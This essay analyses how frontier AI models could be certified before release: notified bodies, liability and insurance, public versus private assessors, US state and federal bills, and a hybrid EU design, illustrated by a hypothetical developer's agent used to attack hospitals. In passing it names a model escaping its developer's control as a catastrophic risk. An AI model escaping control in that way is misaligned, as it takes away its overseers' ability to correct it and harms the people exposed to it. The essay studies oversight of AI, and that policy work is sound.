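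They would then have to prove that the notified body was at fault. A skilled team can search for 300 hours and still miss an attack, so missing one is not necessarily careless. The case would be much stronger if the auditors had read, but not followed up, a report by Tarn's own staff warning that criminals could split an attack across several accounts. Without an accepted test method, both sides would probably hire experts who disagreed about what a careful assessor would have done.

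Causation would be harder to prove than it was in the PIP cases. A woman with a ruptured PIP implant knew which product had injured her. The hospital would need server logs to show that the attackers had used Tarn's agent, and perhaps the certified version of it. It would also have to show that the attack wouldn't have happened if the notified body had refused the certificate. The body could reply that the attackers would have used another company's model.

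Under the Cour de cassation's 2023 ruling, timing also matters. If the auditors should have found a fault in November, they can't be responsible for an attack two months earlier, in September. When a new version of a model comes out every three weeks, the parties might have to reconstruct which version was in use on a given day and which faults it had. Notified bodies should therefore keep the copies they tested, with the full test records, for as long as victims can sue.

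Tarn and the notified body would hold most of the evidence. Prescrire describes a notified body that refused to release data, citing its clients' confidentiality. The EU's new Product Liability Directive addresses this problem for claims against manufacturers. For products sold after 9 December 2026, it treats software as a product and lets courts order disclosure and, in some technically difficult cases, presume a defect or a causal link. Victims needn't prove that the manufacturer was careless.

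But the Directive does not make notified bodies liable, so claims against them still depend on national law. The Directive also compensates only individuals. The patient might use it to claim against Tarn, but the hospital couldn't use it to recover a week's lost income. A law that introduced certificates for AI models could give victims similar rights to evidence against the certifier, while still requiring them to prove fault. If every missed failure made the certifier liable, few organisations would agree to test a new model.

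### Could anyone insure the certifier?

Article 31(9) of the AI Act requires notified bodies to take out "appropriate liability insurance" for their assessments, unless the member state assumes liability under national law or is directly responsible for the assessment. The article sets no minimum amount. The Medical Device Regulation is more specific and requires cover that suits the risk of the devices the body certifies and the scale and geographic reach of its work. The AI Act doesn't require external evaluators who test general-purpose models to carry insurance.

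The PIP case shows how little an insurance policy can cover. According to another report in Le Quotidien du Médecin, PIP's policy with Allianz was capped at €3 million and covered only France and Monaco. Shared equally among the 30,000 French women, that would come to €100 each. In 2013, The Independent estimated that claims against TÜV could in theory exceed €6 billion, since about 400,000 women might each claim around €16,000.

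An insurer normally prices a risk by multiplying the likely cost of a loss by its probability, then adding its own costs and a margin. For ordinary accidents, insurers can estimate both figures from past claims. There are no past claims for a catastrophe caused by a certified AI model, and experts could easily disagree about its probability by a factor of 100. For a €6 billion loss, the annual premium before costs and margin would be €6 million if the yearly probability were one in 1,000, but €60,000 if it were one in 100,000.

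The insurer could make the risk manageable by capping the cover. With a cap of €10 million, the same two estimates would give premiums of €10,000 and €100, and even a badly wrong estimate wouldn't ruin the insurer. But the cap would leave nearly all of a €6 billion loss uninsured. A single cap could also apply to all the victims together. In February 2026 the Cour de cassation treated claims over one defective implant as a single serial loss for insurance purposes, according to the Barreau de Paris (2026). If courts treated a faulty model the same way, 10,000 victims might have to share one €10 million payment, or €1,000 each.

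Insurers usually spread risk over many customers who are unlikely to have losses at the same time. The few assessors of leading models would be hard to insure this way, because they might all use the same tests and miss the same fault. One model could also injure people in many countries on the same day. An insurer could still help by visiting the assessor, reviewing its methods and charging more if they were careless. It would have the most reason to do this if its own potential losses were large.

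Nuclear power is a precedent for insuring a new technology with potentially catastrophic losses. When American companies began building nuclear power stations in the 1950s, private insurers would cover only about $60 million per reactor. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the government added up to $500 million and limited the industry's total liability. This made more money available to victims than private insurance alone would have, but it moved part of the risk to taxpayers and reduced what a careless operator stood to lose.

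For AI models, the provider should pay first, because it earns the most from the model and has the most control over it. A compulsory fund, with contributions from all the leading providers, could cover losses when one of them went bankrupt. The certifier would pay for its own proven carelessness, up to a limit high enough to be a serious loss but low enough to insure, and would have to bear part of each loss itself. The state would cover the rest, as Article 31(9) allows for assessors of high-risk AI systems, and could charge providers a fee for that cover.

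## Notified bodies, public regulators or licensed private evaluators

If the EU decided that someone must check general-purpose models before release, it would still have to choose between notified bodies, a public authority and some other kind of private assessor. The argument for notified bodies has five premises:

1. Some models are dangerous enough to need a check before release.
2. Legislators can specify what the check must establish.
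3. Private bodies can carry out the check better than the state, or sooner.
4. Public supervision keeps those bodies honest.
5. If a body refuses a certificate, the model stays off the market.

The argument depends on all five premises. The second is doubtful while experts still dispute the test methods, and the PIP affair counts against the fourth. The third and fifth help in choosing between the state and private bodies, but the second doesn't, because a public authority would need test methods too.

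### Could private bodies do it better or sooner?

A private testing company can raise salaries without waiting for a parliament to approve a budget, and can serve clients in every member state. By contrast, the EU unit that evaluates models is still small. Private firms may also have more reason to invent better methods, because they can sell them.

Starting third-party assessment of general-purpose AI models sooner is hard to defend if notified bodies are to do it. They are not designated to assess these models, and most would first have to find people who can test one. Specialist evaluators and public institutes could start earlier, and a law could give the job to either.

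Whether private bodies would assess models better than a public regulator depends partly on the number of assessments. Private assessors are most useful when an authority faces thousands of products. If five developers each produced two new generations of model a year, and each generation needed ten assessors for three months, the work would require 25 full-time assessors, with automatic tests for the minor versions in between. The state can afford to pay 25 people the salaries AI companies offer, if legislators allow it.

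The state is also better suited to some of the work. An assessor judging whether a model's answers would help someone make a weapon may need to know why past attempts failed, and governments keep much of that information secret. They can share it more easily with cleared officials than with several competing companies.

A government may go easy on a national champion or punish a company that has criticised it. A private notified body with hundreds of clients has less reason to do either, an advantage that more funding would not give a public regulator. The protection is only partial, because the same government designates the body and can withdraw the designation.

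### Which industries keep assessment in public hands

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine American systems for auditing high-risk industries. It divides each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies did more of this work where possible harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risk, the cost of verifying a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information were high. They also did more where a few companies dominated the market.

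Public bodies are most involved in assessing aviation safety and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. At nuclear plants, they judge the evidence themselves. Radio devices are left mostly to private auditors because there are too many devices for officials to test each one, the possible harm is fairly low, and the tests don't need long trials. The auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body checks the auditors.

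The most capable AI models look more like nuclear plants than radios on nearly all of these measures, although Stein and colleagues note continuing disagreement about how much harm the models could do. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors could handle governance, security and many black-box tests under public oversight. In a jurisdiction the size of the EU, the public body might need hundreds of employees, far more than my figure of 25, because it would also develop methods and supervise the private auditors.

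These findings describe what governments do in only nine cases, and Stein and colleagues didn't measure whether the audits were effective. They also briefly compared the American systems with those in the EU and UK and found no major differences, which seems inconsistent with how medical devices are regulated. In the US, a public agency, the Food and Drug Administration, reviews the riskiest implants itself, while the EU leaves them to notified bodies, so high risk evidently doesn't force a legislature to choose public assessment.

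### What happened when aviation delegated checks to Boeing

Aviation is less public than that ranking suggests. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft but lets some of the manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing had such employees when it developed the 737 MAX.

The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. Boeing first designed it to move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Some of the FAA officials responsible for the aircraft didn't know how powerful the final version was. MCAS could also act on a reading from a single sensor, and after false readings set it off, two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial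 information and that the FAA had failed in its oversight. Congress then tightened the FAA's control over the company employees who act on its behalf.

The Boeing case is weak evidence against notified bodies, because the checkers were Boeing employees, closer to the accredited in-house bodies that some EU product laws allow. It is better evidence of what can happen to an authority that delegates. The FAA kept the formal power to refuse, but it had delegated so much of the work that its officials no longer knew enough to use that power. The same could happen to an AI Office that read notified bodies' reports for ten years without testing any models itself. The case also shows the risk of updates, since MCAS was changed to the dangerous version after officials had looked at a milder one.

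The third premise is therefore reasonably sound for audits of a company's processes, which testing companies already know how to do, but weak for tests of dangerous capabilities.

### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes giving private bodies a larger role than notified bodies have. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments struggle to turn legal aims into technical requirements quickly enough, and that leaving the requirements to industry lets people whom voters cannot remove make choices that involve public values.

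Under their proposal, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions. It licenses and audits private regulators that can show they achieve this outcome, and requires companies to buy services from one of them. The private regulator decides how to achieve the outcome. A private regulator of banks might write software that continually samples their transactions. A notified body has much less freedom, because it checks products against requirements that others have written.

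Hadfield and Clark expect competition to draw investment into such tools. They also think a private regulator could hold licences in many countries, so a developer would not need a separate assessment in each. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the companies choosing a regulator, though he and Hadfield first published the idea in 2019, before Anthropic existed.

The proposal works best where the government can measure the outcome, as with fraud, which is common enough to count. Catastrophes caused by AI models are too rare for that. Suppose a private regulator oversees four models for five years and none of them causes a catastrophe. By the 3/n rule, after those 20 model-years without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 15% per model per year. A careful regulator and a careless one would probably have the same perfect record, so developers would have little reason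 to choose between them on anything but price and convenience. The government could instead measure, for example, how many planted faults each regulator finds, but it would need people who could design those trials. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't suit every circumstance, and catastrophic risk may be one of the exceptions.

### The American state laws

Several US states have passed laws that use parts of this idea. In July 2026, Illinois became the first to require third-party audits. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the law's main duties cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. From 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year.

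Under the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the rules on safety frameworks, including whether it follows its own framework. The developer chooses the auditor, who must have expertise but does not need a licence. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The developer may restrict note-taking and require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises.

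DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the developer redacts the report before sending it to the state, and that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. In the EU, by contrast, a notifying authority can inspect a notified body's files. The Illinois attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is a negligible share.

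California's SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, sets up official recognition for assessors but doesn't require anyone to use them. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. The organizations may charge the companies they assess market rates.

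An earlier version of the law would have given developers a strong reason to take part. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that if a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This change is better for victims, since a presumption would have made a lenient certificate valuable, but it gives developers less reason to pay for an assessment. CIO Dive reports that California also passed AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors.

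Virginia's law only orders a study of independent verification, although Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes the idea, called Virginia the first state to advance it through legislation. Fathom also reports that Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot programme.

Hadfield and Clark's model requires both a duty to use a private regulator and a licence that depends on results. Illinois imposes only the duty, while California has a form of licence but does not require anyone to use a private regulator. None of these laws requires an assessor's approval before an AI model is released.

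### Yearly audits of online platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent private audit at least once a year. The auditor's opinion on the company's compliance can be positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the company has a month to set out how it will respond. It must also publish the audit report, with confidential parts removed.

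The first audit reports on platforms came out in late 2024. They give outsiders far more detail than a notified body's certificate does, but many of the duties they cover are vague. Under the Commission's detailed rules, the platform also supplies the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. An auditor can question these benchmarks but has few accepted alternatives, and auditors of AI models would have the same difficulty.

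The Commission doesn't rely on the audits for enforcement. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million after an investigation it had opened two years earlier, before any audit reports existed. The case suggests that private audits can't replace a regulator that investigates for itself, though they may still lead platforms to fix problems quietly.

*Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) warns of "audit capture", in which companies use their market power against auditors. It reserves the term "third party" for assessors with no contract with the company, so the platforms' auditors and notified bodies both count as second parties. The paper proposes giving researchers, journalists and campaign groups access as well. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from platforms, but the AI Act has no equivalent for models. Hartmann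 and colleagues, as academics and members of civil society, would benefit from this access themselves. It would still be a useful addition because such researchers don't need the company's business, but it couldn't replace a check before release, since most of their work begins once a product is in use.

### Federal practice and proposals in the United States

The US government has no statutory licence for AI models, but on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In October the legal publication Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. An executive order in June had also set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. A public authority can evidently act fast, but without published criteria, companies can't easily prepare for its decisions and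 outsiders can't tell whether those decisions are about safety.

In June, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would license private verifiers to oversee the most advanced models. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, if a model broke the rules or posed an imminent threat, the verifier would tell the US attorney general and those of participating states, who could ask a court for an injunction or penalties. The draft would also override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

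In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which keeps independent audits and incident reporting and sets heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its supporters will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. It too would require outside evaluators to assess the largest developers. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. They could take payment from the developer as long as it didn't depend on the result. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hashim (2026)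 notes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them.

To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluator, and it would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Hashim does praise the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

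The table compares these arrangements with notified bodies.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the assessor | Who pays | Who decides | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notified bodies for models (hypothetical) | The provider, from bodies that a state has designated | The provider | The notified body | The notified body, if authorities enforce its refusal |
| Evaluation by the AI Office (current EU law) | The Commission | The public | The Commission | The Commission, if it chooses to intervene |
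| Regulatory market (proposal) | The developer, from licensed private regulators | The developer | The private regulator, within goals set by government | Whoever the law empowers |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | The auditor reports, and the attorney general may sue | Nobody, on the strength of the audit |
| California's SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an assessment | Usually the developer | The assessor, with no legal effect on release | Nobody, on the strength of the assessment |
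| Digital Services Act audits | The platform | The platform | The auditor gives an opinion, and the Commission enforces the law | Nobody, since the service is already running |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | The developer, from licensed verifiers | Probably the developer | The verifier reports, and attorneys general may sue | A court |
| Leaked Anthropic bill (draft) | The developer, from evaluators without a licence | The developer | The evaluator reports, and the Commerce Department may sue | A federal court |

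### Would anyone enforce a refusal?

Notified bodies have one clear advantage over most of the private arrangements in the table. A product that needs a certificate stays off the market until a body issues one, so delay hurts the company, whereas under the leaked bill delay would help it. Suppose an evaluator finds that Tarn's new agent can attack hospitals, and the experts need two months to settle whether the finding is right. Customers would have to wait those two months if the agent needed a certificate, but under the bill they could use it in the meantime unless the court acted sooner.

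The fifth premise is about political and commercial pressure. If a notified body refused a model that a large European industry was waiting for and American customers already had, European companies would complain to ministers that they were falling behind. The body would be a private firm with perhaps a few hundred million euros in revenue, and a much richer developer could sue it for lost sales. The EU has already given way to similar pressure over the medical device deadlines.

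But refusing a new version is easier than withdrawing an old one. Hospitals and factories don't depend on an unreleased model, and they can usually keep using its predecessor. The June episode in the United States also shows that a leading developer, Anthropic, will take models off the market when a government orders it to. A private body's refusal would need similar official support. The Commission would have to fine any provider that released a model without a certificate and defend the body's right to refuse.

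A well-enforced refusal would keep the model from customers in the EU, but it would not stop an attacker elsewhere from using it against a European hospital, or the company from using it internally. The fifth premise is therefore plausible for sales of hosted models within the EU, provided that a public authority backs the refusal, but much weaker for the harms that worry people most.

### What the interested parties want

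Compulsory certification of models would create a new market for testing companies. The industry's published positions mostly concern other products. For example, the TÜV-Verband has called for an EU compliance agency, and BSI has called for strict designation rules, which would suit large, established firms.

AI companies want predictable rules, and they would rather follow one set than 50. In June 2026 Anthropic called for mandatory independent testing and for government power to block dangerous models, Quartz reported. It also proposed fines tied to global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthropic's leaked draft bill is much more cautious about blocking. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, the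 company's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft translated ideas from the June framework and didn't include everything Anthropic wanted in law. Cimino also said that Anthropic would rewrite the wording on state laws. The government had withdrawn Anthropic's models four months earlier, so it is understandable that the company wants a judge to decide such cases. But the bill is better evidence than the June framework of what Anthropic was prepared to ask Congress for.

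Campaigners objected most to the court's role. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the bill requires the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of failing to block it. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes AI auditing and so has a stake in how the field develops, argued that a law overriding state rules should at least let federal rules change over time. Her argument is persuasive even if one likes the rest of the bill, because a fixed list of risks and tests would soon be out of date.

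Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group whose work includes the risks of advanced AI, predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The study of New York garages found much the same thing, but those garages had licences, so licensing alone wouldn't prevent it. Groups like LawAI and Encode don't sell audits, but their influence and funding depend partly on how seriously people take catastrophic risk, so they too have an interest in the outcome.

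### A mixed design

The EU could divide the work according to what each institution does well, with notified bodies auditing a provider's processes and a public authority testing its models for dangerous capabilities. Stein and colleagues recommend a similar division.

The AI Office would choose a notified body, paid from a levy on developers, to audit Tarn's processes every year. The Office's own evaluators would test each new generation of Tarn's model in biology and cybersecurity, with access to the weights and help from contracted specialists. They would also run secret automated tests on the versions in between. Tarn could release a new generation only if its process had been approved and the Office had judged the test results acceptable.

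Officials rather than a testing company would then set the limits on dangerous capabilities and be politically accountable for them. They could use classified information, and testing models themselves would make them less likely than the FAA to lose the knowledge needed to challenge a company. The notified body would check records in detail, which a small public team would have little time to do.

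The two sides would have to share what they found. If the auditors learned from staff messages that engineers had trained the model on solutions to hacking competitions, they should tell the testers that day. The law would therefore need to override the notified body's duty of confidentiality towards Tarn, at least for disclosures to the AI Office.

The public tests arguably make the notified body unnecessary, because the Office could hire auditors directly and might manage the work with only a handful of providers to assess. Using notified bodies would still be convenient, since they would bring experienced staff and an established system for designation, refusals and appeals, so legislators would not have to create one.

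The weakest point of the design is the public authority's capacity to reject models in time. If the Office had too few evaluators, a backlog of new models would build up, and legislators would probably respond by setting a deadline after which models were approved automatically. An overworked Office would then approve models that nobody had tested. Tarn would still have its process certificate, which customers could easily take as proof that someone had checked the model.
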